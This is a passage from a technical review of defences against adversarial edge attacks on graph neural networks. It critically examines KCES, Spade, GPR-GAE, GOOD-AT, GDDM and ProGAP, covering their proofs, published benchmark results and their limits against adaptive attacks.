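KCES and Spade rank edges by how much they matter to a model that learns from the graph, whereas GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. KCES measures how much deleting an edge would change the difficulty of learning the labels, and Spade compares the graph with the way a trained network arranges its nodes. KCES beat older defences in nearly all of its published tests, but none of those tests used an attack designed against KCES, and its theory doesn't show that the edges it deletes are harmful. The experiment on Spade mostly measures the accuracy lost by deleting legitimate edges.

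### How KCES scores an edge

Like GCN-Jaccard, KCES runs before training. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, start with one round of GCN message passing without any learned weights, and rescale each node's result to length 1. They then take the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every pair of results and convert it into an entry of a table called the Gram matrix:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\arccos c_{ij}}{\pi}\right)$$

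An entry is 1/2 when two nodes have the same aggregated features and 0 when their features are at right angles. The graph kernel complexity (GKC) combines this table with a label $y_i$ for each of the $N$ nodes:

$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}$$

The complexity is low when similar nodes have similar labels. For two nodes with labels of +1 or −1 and an entry of $h$ between them, it is $2/(1/2 + h)$ if the labels agree and $2/(1/2 - h)$ if they differ. Both are 4 when $h$ is 0. As the nodes become more alike, the complexity falls towards 2 if the labels agree. If they differ, it grows without limit, because it is hard to learn different labels for nearly identical inputs.

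The defender knows few of the true labels. KCES therefore groups the nodes by their aggregated features with K-means, a standard clustering method, and uses the clusters as labels. The number of clusters equals the number of classes. The score of an edge is the change in complexity that results from deleting it:

$$\mathrm{KC}(i,j) = \left|\,\mathrm{GKC} - \mathrm{GKC}_{-(i,j)}\right|$$

The example edge in the section on feature similarity raises the cosine similarity of its two nodes from 0.38 to 0.80. If those nodes belong to different clusters, the edge raises their complexity from 5.3 to 11.0, which gives it a score of 5.7. If they belong to the same cluster, it lowers their complexity from 3.2 to 2.4, for a score of 0.8. KCES scores every edge, then deletes a fixed share of them, starting with the highest scores. Any graph neural network can then train on the remaining graph.

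The complexity measure comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019), where it clearly separated true labels from random ones on two image datasets. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (Ki, Choi and Chung, 2023) used it to score individual data points by how much the complexity drops when each is removed. That drop can't be negative, because the formula for it is a square. Deleting an edge, however, can raise or lower the complexity, and KCES ignores the direction of the change. It can therefore delete a genuine edge because that edge makes the labels much easier to learn.

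### What the error bound proves

Jia and colleagues present the score as grounded in theory, unlike the rules of thumb behind GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD. They extend Arora and colleagues' result to graphs and derive this bound, which holds with high probability:

$$\text{test error without edge } (i,j) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KC}(i,j)} + \varepsilon_N$$

The last term shrinks as the number of nodes grows. The bound limits the error after an edge is deleted, and a higher score raises that limit. Taken literally, the bound gives its weakest guarantee for the edges that KCES deletes. A bound that accounted for whether the deletion raises or lowers the complexity would be more useful. In the example with different clusters, deleting the edge lowers the complexity to 5.3, whose square root is 2.3, but the formula above adds the square roots of 11.0 and 5.7 to get 5.7. The bound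 also covers the deletion of only one edge, while KCES deletes hundreds or thousands at once.

The proof also needs several assumptions that real systems don't meet:

- The network has a single round of message passing, and training changes only its first layer of weights.
- The hidden layer is extremely wide. In the accompanying result on training error, the required width grows with the seventh power of the number of nodes, a factor of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for Cora. The GCN in the experiments had 16 hidden units on that graph.
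- The labels are the true ones, not clusters.
- The adjacency matrix, with self-links, has full rank. Two linked nodes with the same other neighbours have identical rows, so one such pair is enough to break this condition. The two triangles in the section on low rank break it too.

The proof also seems to have a gap. Arora and colleagues assumed that the training examples are independent. Jia and colleagues include a lemma stating that the aggregated features of different nodes are independent if the original features are. This is not true in general, because the sums for two linked nodes both contain the features of both nodes.

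The published version, *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026), drops that lemma but still applies the result for independent examples. It replaces the full-rank condition with a direct assumption that the Gram matrix is invertible, which the same pairs of nodes would violate. It is also more careful about what a high score means, stating that the score ignores direction and that high-scoring edges in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful. The case for deleting high-scoring edges therefore depends on experiments.

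### KCES in its original tests

One experiment compared the scores before and after Metattack on Cora and Pubmed. On the clean graphs, nearly all the scores were close to zero. The attack added a long tail of high scores, and pruning removed most of it. Deleting the highest-scoring edges from the attacked graphs maintained or improved accuracy, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones generally reduced it, often by more than random deletion did. This is good evidence that the ranking helps identify the edges Metattack added.

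The main tests used five graphs, including Flickr, a social network with 7,575 nodes and 239,738 edges. The five attacks were Metattack, Nettack, DICE, random changes, and MINMAX, which comes from the paper that introduced the PGD attack. Nettack targeted nodes with more than ten edges, and the other attacks could change 25% of all edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the results for Metattack in the last five columns.

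| Graph | Clean, GCN | Clean, KCES | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 96.0 | 63.1 | 81.3 | – | 65.2 | 82.7 |
| Cora | 83.7 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 75.3 | 63.4 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 73.0 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 72.1 | 86.5 |
| Flickr | 56.2 | 76.3 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

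KCES had the best result in 24 of the 25 combinations of graph and attack. The 2026 paper repeats these results and compares KCES with more methods. One of them, AirGNN, beat KCES under Nettack on Citeseer (77.8% to 76.1%) and Flickr (75.6% to 73.5%), which leaves KCES ahead in 23. KCES also works on Polblogs, where GCN-Jaccard can't run.

Some of the rival methods scored much lower here than in their own papers. On Pubmed, Pro-GNN scored almost 15 points lower than in its original test with the same attack and budget. The undefended GCN scored about 29 points lower than in that test, so the attack was probably more damaging here.

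On Cora, KCES did better after Metattack (83.0%) than after random changes (79.7%). This fits the idea that deliberate attacks affect the scores in a detectable way that random noise doesn't. But Jia and colleagues attacked each graph before applying the defence, and neither paper tested an adaptive attack. An attacker who has the graph and its features could compute the same scores, since KCES uses no trained model or secret information.

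The results depend little on the clustering. When Jia and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 30, accuracy on Cora after Metattack stayed between 79.9% and 81.3%. This whole range is below the 83.0% reported in the main results for the same attack and budget. The standard deviation reported with that 83.0% is only 0.08 points, so it can't cover all the variation between experiments.

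### How much of the graph KCES deletes

The defender must choose what share of edges to delete. In 2026 the team tried shares from 10% to 90% and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the validation nodes. For the experiment on score distributions, they used 25% on Cora and 75% on Pubmed.

The 75% figure for Pubmed is much higher than the share of false edges. If Metattack adds edges equal to 25% of the original number, a fifth of the attacked graph's edges are false. Deleting 75% of that graph's edges removes at least two-thirds of the genuine citations, even if KCES finds every false one. Accuracy stays high after this deletion, which suggests that Pubmed's node features account for much of the accuracy. In the original tests of Pro-GNN, a network that ignored the edges scored about 84% on this graph.

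On Flickr the graph seems to hurt accuracy. The undefended GCN was more accurate after random changes to the edges (62.8%) than before (56.2%), and every filter that deletes edges between unlike nodes raised accuracy on the clean graph by about 18 points or more. Jia and colleagues suggest that large real graphs contain many noisy edges and that pruning helps by removing them. That may be right, but a filter can also score well here by making the classifier depend less on the graph. Comparing the filters with a features-only network, like the baseline Mujkanovic and colleagues used, would separate these explanations, but neither paper lists one among the main methods it compares against.

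In practice KCES relies on homophily, as GCN-Jaccard does, although Jia and colleagues described KCES in 2025 as free of heuristic assumptions about the graph. The 2026 paper acknowledges that KCES may help less where neighbours tend to differ, because its clusters come from features averaged over neighbours. It also reports only limited gains against attacks on features.

### Running times

The algorithm, as printed in 2025, rebuilds and inverts the Gram matrix for every edge. Pubmed has 44,325 edges, and its Gram matrix has 19,717 rows and columns. One inversion by standard methods takes on the order of $8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so scoring every edge would take more than $10^{17}$. The appendix gives no shortcut, and the paper calls the method computationally efficient but reports no running times.

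Ki and colleagues avoided this problem for data points. Removing a point deletes one row and one column of the matrix, so a single inversion is enough for all the scores. Removing an edge is more complicated because it changes the number of edges at both of its nodes, which changes the weights in message passing and therefore the aggregated features of all their neighbours.

The 2026 version supplies the missing shortcuts. It works with a sample of nodes, limits each calculation to the part of the graph near the edge, and updates the old inverse instead of computing a new one. The scores don't depend on each other, so many processors can share the work. On Pubmed, under a Metattack with a budget of 10%, the total times for any filtering and 200 rounds of training were:

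| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 2.3 | 1,484 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.5 | 1,490 |
| KCES | 6.4 | 1,539 |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 | 6,266 |
| GNNGuard | 415 | 9,689 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 | 17,518 |

KCES also ran on ogbn-arxiv, a graph with more than a million edges on which Pro-GNN ran out of memory. Under an attack built for large graphs, with a budget of 10%, KCES had an accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 69.3% on the clean graph. The other methods that ran, including the undefended ones, scored between 37% and 54%. KCES again did best, but it recovered much less of the lost accuracy than it did on the small graphs.

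### Spade scores

The Spade score began as a measure of robustness for image classifiers. *SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) built one graph that links each image to the most similar images, and a second that links images with similar model outputs. If two images are neighbours in the first graph but far apart in the second, a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output. On one image dataset, the 100 highest-scoring edges joined images that were on average 11.4 steps apart in the output graph, compared with 6.8 for random edges. Cheng and colleagues used the scores to choose which images needed stronger adversarial training, not to delete anything.

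Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, turned the score into an edge filter with four steps:

1. Train a graph neural network on the graph and take each node's representation from its last hidden layer.
2. Build a second graph that links each node to those with the most similar representations.
3. Score every edge of the original graph by comparing the two graphs.
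4. Delete the highest-scoring edges and use the remaining graph as the network's new input.

The third step uses the Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - A$, in which $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of edges. If every node $p$ has a number $x_p$, then $x^{\top}Lx$ is the sum of $(x_p - x_q)^2$ over all edges. With $L_X$ for the original graph and $L_Y$ for the graph of representations, the method looks for numbers that make $x^{\top}L_Xx$ large compared with $x^{\top}L_Yx$. Such numbers differ greatly between nodes that share an original edge but little between nodes with similar representations. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_s$ of $L_Y^{+}L_X$, where $L_Y^{+}$ is a generalised inverse of $L_Y$, and the eigenvalues $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_s$ measure their strength. The score is

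$$\mathrm{Spade}(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \zeta_i\left(v_i(p) - v_i(q)\right)^2$$

An edge scores high if it joins nodes that the network places far apart. The eigenvectors depend on the whole graph, so adding one edge can change every score, as a later section discusses.

A high score means something different here than it does for images. In Cheng and colleagues' input graph, an edge exists only because two images are similar, so a large distance between their outputs suggests a fault in the model. But a citation may join papers that belong to different classes, and a good network should give them distant outputs. The representations also come from a network trained on the unfiltered graph, so after a poisoning attack, the false edges will already have influenced them.

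### The Citeseer experiment

Wang's introduction mentions three networks and three graphs, but the paper gives results only for a GCN on Citeseer. Pruning removed the 20% of edges with the highest scores, about 900 citations. The attack then went through the test papers that the GCN had classified correctly and linked each to a paper of a different class with a similar representation. Wang added the same false edges to the original graph and the pruned one, without retraining either GCN. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

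| False edges, as a share of the original edges | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| 15% and above | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The results stop changing at 15% because the attack could find only 678 suitable edges, roughly one for each correctly classified test paper.

A defender needs high accuracy under attack, and the original graph was more accurate than the pruned graph in every row except the last. Wang still concludes that pruning substantially improves robustness with a modest tradeoff. The pruned graph did lose less accuracy under attack, but it started 2.2 points lower, and a model that ignored the edges would lose none. In the last row, the pruned graph led by 0.1 points, which is one paper in the standard Citeseer test set of 1,000 papers, according to Kipf and Welling. Wang also reports the best test accuracy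 from 200 rounds of training, which requires the test labels and could easily shift a result by more than one paper. Wang leaves a fairer stopping rule to future work.

The order of the steps matters even more, because the false edges were added after the pruning and the filter could not remove any of them. Every edge it deleted was genuine, and losing those 900 citations caused a 2.2-point drop, exactly as large as the drop the 678 false edges caused on the original graph. The experiment therefore clearly measures the damage pruning can do to a clean graph, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Spade scores can identify an attacker's edges.

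The attack was also weak, with one false edge for most targets. Wang chose the false edges using the GCN trained on the original graph, so the attack was transferred to the GCN trained on the pruned graph. This may partly explain why the second GCN's accuracy barely changed. A more informative test would add the false edges before pruning and compare Spade with randomly deleting the same number of edges, as Jia and colleagues did for KCES.

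## Training a separate purifier: GPR-GAE and its rivals

KCES and Spade score edges with a fixed formula. A defender can instead train a model on examples of false edges so that it learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. GPR-GAE is a purifier trained this way, and it works independently of the classifier. In its original tests, it kept far more accuracy than adversarial training, even when the attacker knew the defence. Its rivals GOOD-AT, GDDM and ProGAP learn from other kinds of examples. All four need a clean graph to learn from, and most of the evidence for each comes from the team that built it.

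### Adversarial training and its two aims

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly attacks the training graph and trains the classifier to still predict the original labels. The method requires no assumptions about what false edges look like, so an attacker has none to exploit. Early attempts on graphs added little robustness. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, got better results by using classifiers that learn how much weight to give neighbours at each distance and attacks that limit the changes around each node.

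Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial training can train a graph model on labels that no longer fit. An attack on an image is usually too faint to change what the image shows. But when the limit on edge changes is set for a whole citation graph, an attacker can replace most of the neighbours of a paper with only two or three citations. Its new neighbourhood may be typical of another class, but the model is still trained to predict the old label.

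Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, add that one classifier has to serve two aims. They split the quantity that adversarial training minimises into two parts:

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{mean loss on unaffected nodes}) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{worst-case mean loss on affected nodes})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes with no changed edge within the classifier's reach, which is two steps for a two-layer GCN. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$, so the classifier learns less from clean neighbourhoods. Defenders therefore train with small budgets, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to larger attacks.

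The formula only sorts the nodes into two groups, so it doesn't measure how strongly the two aims conflict. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness among seven defences, though none of them used adversarial training. Lee and Park address the conflict by training an ordinary classifier on the clean graph and leaving robustness to a purifier that uses no class labels.

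### How GPR-GAE learns to repair a graph

GPR-GAE is a graph auto-encoder, a model that encodes a graph as vectors and reconstructs its edges from them. To train it, Lee and Park damage a clean graph at random:

1. They add random false edges, one and a half times as many as the graph has.
2. They remove 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the false ones.
3. They give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

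In training, a graph with 1,000 edges gains 1,500 random false ones and then loses 500 edges at random, which leaves 2,000, of which 1,200 are false. The purifier gives each original or added edge a score between 0 and 1, and training pushes the scores towards 1 for original edges and 0 for false ones. Learning from random damage rather than a particular attack should help the purifier generalise, but a random false edge usually joins unrelated nodes, and an attacker can choose less obvious ones.

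The encoder has eight filters, numbered 0 to 7. Filter $k$ combines information from up to $k$ steps away:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\,\tilde{A}^{m} H^{(0)}$$

$H^{(0)}$ is a learned transformation of the node features, and $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-links. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ once collects information from direct neighbours, so multiplying $m$ times collects it along paths of $m$ steps. The model learns the coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$, which can be negative.

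Negative coefficients address a problem described earlier for GNNGuard, where message passing made the two ends of a false edge more alike. In that example, the cosine similarity of the vectors (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) rose from 0.38 to 0.80. If each node instead subtracts a quarter of the other's vector, the results are (0.95, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.95), and the similarity falls to −0.10. Two nodes with identical vectors would remain identical to each other. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did poorly under attack.

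To score an edge, a small network takes the outputs of all eight filters for both nodes, scores the pair in each order, and averages the two results. The average becomes the edge's new weight, and the purifier runs again on the reweighted graph. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if the weights change by no more than 0.1%. The classifier receives these weights without a cut-off, so GPR-GAE reweights edges and doesn't delete them. Lee and Park's estimate of the computation counts only pairs that already share an edge, so the purifier apparently can't restore edges that an attacker has deleted.

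In a test on Citeseer, a single round followed by a cut-off gave higher clean accuracy than the full procedure but lost more accuracy under attack.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Lee and Park prove that the repeated corrections settle on a stable graph if the purifier $f$ brings similar graphs closer together:

$$\lVert f(G_1) - f(G_2)\rVert \le L\,\lVert G_1 - G_2\rVert \quad \text{with } L < 1$$

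Each round then reduces the distance to the final graph to at most $L$ times its previous value. The measured value of $L$ on Cora was 0.40, and at that rate five rounds leave about 1% of the original distance. Measured values on six graphs ranged from 0.28 to 0.46.

They took each measurement by adding random edges to the test graph, comparing 100 pairs of the resulting graphs and keeping the largest ratio. The true $L$ could be higher, especially for edges an attacker has chosen carefully. A purifier can also converge to a graph other than the clean one. For example, a purifier that turned every input into the same useless graph would have an $L$ of 0 and converge at once. Repeated purification can converge to the clean graph only if the purifier leaves that graph unchanged, which training encourages but can't ensure for a test graph not used in training.

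### Attacks that take the purifier into account

Lee and Park test only evasion attacks. They follow Gosch and colleagues in hiding the test nodes during training, so the model can't memorise their edges. The attacks are PRBCD, which uses gradients to search random blocks of possible edges, and LRBCD, a version that also limits the changes around each node. The budget is relative to the number of edges of the attacked nodes. On Cora the test nodes make up a tenth of the graph, so a budget of 0.5 amounts to about 5% of all edges, aimed at the test nodes.

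The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora against attackers who know the full model, including the purifier. GPRGNN is a classifier with one filter of the kind described above. Adversarial training used PRBCD attacks with a budget of 0.2.

| Model | Clean | PRBCD, 0.1 | PRBCD, 0.25 | PRBCD, 0.5 | LRBCD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 | 51.7 |
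| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 75.6 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 59.1 |

With an attack budget of 0.5, GPRGNN scored 64.2% with GPR-GAE, while the best adversarially trained model scored 48.5%. Adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 1.6 points compared with similar training without attacks, whereas GPR-GAE never lowered any classifier's by more than 0.9. The purifier also beat adversarial training on Citeseer, Cora-ML, Pubmed and Chameleon, a graph whose neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels. However, the largest budget is well above the 0.2 used in adversarial training, and Lee and Park don't report any models trained with more.

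These attacks are stronger tests than most new defences face. Gradients can pass through every step of GPR-GAE, unlike GCN-Jaccard's cut-off, so the attack can directly target the purifier and classifier together. Lee and Park also tried eight attack objectives and three block sizes and kept the most damaging settings. But PRBCD and LRBCD are closely related, and the team didn't try a gradient-free attack, such as the evolutionary search in *EvA*.

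They also give no result for a network that ignores the edges. Such a network scored 62.1% on Cora in the original tests of Pro-GNN, which used different training data. The scores of 61% to 64% at the largest budget may therefore mean that the purifier kept the graph from hurting accuracy but recovered little useful information from it.

### From Citeseer to a graph with a million edges

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with other purifiers under transferred attacks, computed with PRBCD on an undefended GCN. The largest graph is the full ogbn-arxiv (OGB-arXiv), with 169,343 nodes and 1,157,799 edges. EvenNet, one of the rivals, is a classifier that ignores neighbours an odd number of steps away. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means the method ran out of memory.

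| Graph | Budget | GCN, no defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GOOD-AT | EvenNet | Soft-Median-GDC | GCN with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | none | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.25 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 68.7 |
| Citeseer | 0.5 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 37.5 | 66.4 |
| Pubmed | none | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
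| Pubmed | 0.25 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 73.5 |
| Pubmed | 0.5 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| OGB-arXiv | none | 70.8 | 67.6 | – | – | 66.2 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.25 | 43.1 | 43.9 | – | – | 46.7 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | – | – | 39.0 | 35.7 | 42.3 |

On Citeseer and Pubmed, GPR-GAE lost less than five points of accuracy at the largest attack budget, while the undefended GCN lost more than 45. On OGB-arXiv, GPR-GAE's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 42.3%, and the GCN's fell from 70.8% to 33.1%. GPR-GAE was still the best defence on this graph, but only 3.3 points ahead of EvenNet. KCES also recovered much less accuracy on it than on small graphs, so success on the usual citation graphs does not reliably predict success on larger ones.

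GPR-GAE can run on a graph as large as OGB-arXiv because its computation grows linearly with the number of edges, which it can process in batches. A gradient attack can't use the same batches and needs too much memory, so Lee and Park ran no adaptive attack on this graph. They suggest that the memory requirement could count as an advantage. It may slow an attacker down, but it also means that nobody knows how well the purifier would do there against an attack that needs less memory.

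### GOOD-AT: twenty detectors trained on attacks

GOOD-AT keeps the attacks from adversarial training but uses them to train edge detectors instead of the classifier. Li and colleagues reason that false edges are separate items, unlike the faint noise in an attacked image, so a defender who can recognise them can simply remove them. The method has four steps:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
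2. Attack the graph with PGD several times. The attack has a random element, so each run gives different false edges.
3. For each attacked graph, train a small network to tell the false edges from the original ones, using the features and GCN outputs of both nodes.
4. At test time, delete an edge if any detector flags it.

Li and colleagues used up to 20 detectors. Deleting every edge that any detector flags makes it hard for a false edge to get through, but it also adds up the detectors' mistakes. If each detector independently flagged a random 1% of the genuine edges, 20 detectors would delete about 18% of them. In Lee and Park's tests, GOOD-AT lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points on Citeseer and 2.1 on Pubmed.

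On Mujkanovic and colleagues' 2022 collection of evasion attacks, GOOD-AT scored at least 0.54 on Cora against every set, close to the 0.61 that a GCN would score if the attacks had no effect. None of those attacks took GOOD-AT into account, so Li and colleagues designed two that did. One runs PGD as usual and discards every edge that a detector flags, and the other penalises such edges during the search. With a budget of 15% on Cora, they reduced GOOD-AT's accuracy to 76.5% and 78.6%, compared with 81.6% under ordinary PGD. An undefended GCN scored 66.4% under ordinary PGD. Another table in the paper gives GOOD-AT only 76.8% under ordinary PGD with 20 detectors.

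From these results they conjecture a trade-off in which false edges that do more harm differ more from genuine edges and are easier to detect. Two attacks are weak evidence for this. The first chooses its edges without considering the detectors and then discards many of them, so it never searches for the most harmful edges that would escape detection. The second does search for them, but a better search might find more.

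Li and colleagues did not test on large graphs and do not report running times. GOOD-AT ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv, which Lee and Park attribute to the PGD attacks used in its training, because these work on the full matrix of node pairs.

### GDDM: regrowing the graph from nothing

A diffusion model learns to undo gradual damage to its data. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to purification with GDDM, first released in January 2025. Training removes edges from a clean graph at random until none remain, and the model learns to restore them. It uses only the number of edges each node has, not the node's features.

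To purify an attacked graph, GDDM starts with no edges and regrows them step by step, keeping only those that the attacked graph also contains. It therefore acts as a filter and can't restore edges that the attack deleted. It stops at a preset size, between 70% and 95% of the attacked graph, and then removes edges between dissimilar nodes if at least one of the two nodes has few edges. Without the restriction to edges in the attacked graph, accuracy on Cora was 42.4% regardless of the attack budget, so the diffusion model is of little use by itself.

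When an attack targets specific nodes, GDDM regenerates only those nodes' edges and keeps the rest of the graph. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly after Nettack poisoned the graph with five changes per target. The last column shows results for GDDM without this targeted procedure.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | DiffSP | GDDM | GDDM, whole graph regrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
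| Cora | 57.6 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 62.1 |
| Citeseer | 43.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 79.1 |
| Pubmed | 65.8 | 83.5 | 77.4 | out of memory | 86.9 | 77.4 |

The targeted procedure needs a list of the nodes under attack, which a defender normally doesn't have. Without that list, GDDM did worse than GCN-Jaccard on both Cora and Pubmed. A defender could treat each node as a target in turn, but that would take a separate run for every node.

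*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffSP, another diffusion purifier, which adds more noise around nodes that seem to be under attack. Luo, Sun and colleagues designed it for evasion attacks, so Nettack's poisoning is outside its intended use. They list its running time as a problem for future work. On Cora, He and colleagues measured 23.6 seconds per training round for DiffSP and 2.45 for GDDM, compared with about 0.01 for GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD.

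GDDM can avoid retraining on a new graph because its network uses only edge counts. Its Pubmed results, for example, come from a model trained on Cora. Transfer depends on the two graphs having a similar distribution of edges per node. A model trained on QM9, a collection of molecules, scored 69.7% on Pubmed, compared with 86.9% for the model trained on Cora.

### ProGAP: reusing a detector on other graphs

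Xue and colleagues designed ProGAP in 2026 to transfer more knowledge from one graph to another. Its edge detector, like GOOD-AT's detectors, trains on false edges generated by PGD. It combines a learned score for each edge with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. After training, the detector stays fixed, and ProGAP learns two short vectors for each new graph. It adds one to the features of nodes with few edges and the other to the features of nodes unlike their neighbours. It also extends both to nodes linked mainly to such vulnerable nodes. ProGAP then deletes edges that score below a threshold.

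The team trained detectors on Pubmed and on two Amazon product networks, Computers and Photo, and tested them on four citation graphs under poisoning. One of the three versions of ProGAP had the best accuracy in 22 of 28 tests. When Metattack changed 50% of the edges, the detector trained on Pubmed gave 77.3% accuracy on Cora and 69.7% on Citeseer, compared with 44.1% and 52.0% for GCN-SVD. Removing the detector's learned score lowered accuracy on Cora at a 25% budget from 77.4% to 62.8%, and removing its feature similarity lowered it to 65.7%. Removing either of the added vectors lowered accuracy by less than three points.

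ProGAP was also fast. On Pubmed it took 10.1 seconds in total, compared with 53.5 for GPR-GAE and 169.5 for GCN-SVD. Xue and colleagues don't say whether the 10.1 seconds include training the detector on the first graph. (GCN-SVD took only 6.6 seconds on Pubmed in the tests of KCES, so times from different papers aren't comparable.)

In the adaptive tests, ProGAP scored 71.5% on Cora under evasion, compared with 63.2% for Soft-Median-GDC and 59.0% for an undefended GCN. The paper describes these attacks in one place as targeting classical defences and in another as using complete information about ProGAP, so it is unclear how closely they were tailored to ProGAP. On Pubmed, even the undefended GCN still scored 82.4%, so the attack was too weak to separate the methods.

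### Where the clean graph comes from

GPR-GAE treats every edge in its training graph as genuine. After a poisoning attack, that graph contains the attacker's edges, so the purifier would learn to preserve them. Lee and Park therefore limit their claims to evasion attacks.

GOOD-AT has the same limit, so Li and colleagues defend against poisoning differently. They train a network on features alone, let it label the test nodes it is most confident about, and train a GCN on those nodes after cutting their edges to the original training nodes. This works because most poisoning attacks concentrate on the training nodes. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Cora, 99% of its changes touched a training node, compared with 19% of the original edges. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can avoid this defence by spreading the changes out, but the attack then does less damage. At a 20%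 budget, a GCN kept 66.8% accuracy when the changes were spread out, compared with 60.3% when they were concentrated.

He and colleagues tested GDDM against poisoning, but the method learns from a clean graph. In the tests on Cora and Citeseer, it apparently learned from the clean version of the same graph the attacker then poisoned. A defender who had that version could train the classifier on it. Transferring GDDM from Cora to Pubmed avoids this problem, as does using a ProGAP detector from another graph. The defender still has to find a similar enough clean graph and trust that nobody has tampered with it.

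### Retests by rival teams

Xue and colleagues come closest to testing GPR-GAE independently, using it as a baseline. On Pubmed it did well, scoring 84.9% on the clean graph and 81.3% after Metattack changed 50% of the edges, while the GCN fell from 84.0% to 65.6%. On Cora it scored 66.1% on the clean graph and 65.2% after the same attack. This drop of less than one point suggests that the classifier was hardly using the edges.

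Poisoned training data can't explain the low score on clean Cora, where Lee and Park had found that their purifier barely lowered accuracy. The settings may not have suited Xue and colleagues' version of the task, and a team presenting a competing method has little reason to tune a baseline. The same caution applies to Lee and Park's results for GOOD-AT and to He and colleagues' results for DiffSP. Xue and colleagues left GPR-GAE out of their adaptive tests, so the only adaptive attacks on it in these studies are the ones Lee and Park chose.

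## What it costs to repeat a static filter as edges arrive

After describing GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard in *Spear and Shield*, Lee and colleagues rejected static defences for interaction streams, partly because reapplying them at every new interaction would be "computationally prohibitive". This is true of Pro-GNN and, on large graphs, of any method that stores a weight for every pair of nodes. It isn't true of filters that score an edge from its two endpoints, and on a small stream even GCN-SVD could probably run fast enough. But however fast the filter runs, genuine edges can come to look suspicious, and a temporal model may already have learned from the false ones.

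### What Lee and colleagues tested

They give no running times for repeated filtering, but they adapted two static defences to streams, and neither adapted version reruns a whole filter. TGN-SVD computes one low-rank approximation from all the interactions in the training set and uses its entries to weight each interaction in the training loss. TGN-Cosine, modelled on GNNGuard, drops an interaction if the two nodes' current representations are too different.

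TGN-Cosine adds only one comparison per interaction to TGN's existing computation, so Lee and colleagues had themselves made one of the three defences fast enough to run on a stream. However, it did not improve accuracy when an attacker added false interactions equal to 30% of the genuine ones on Wikipedia. TGN's MRR was 59.6 with the filter and 60.0 without it.

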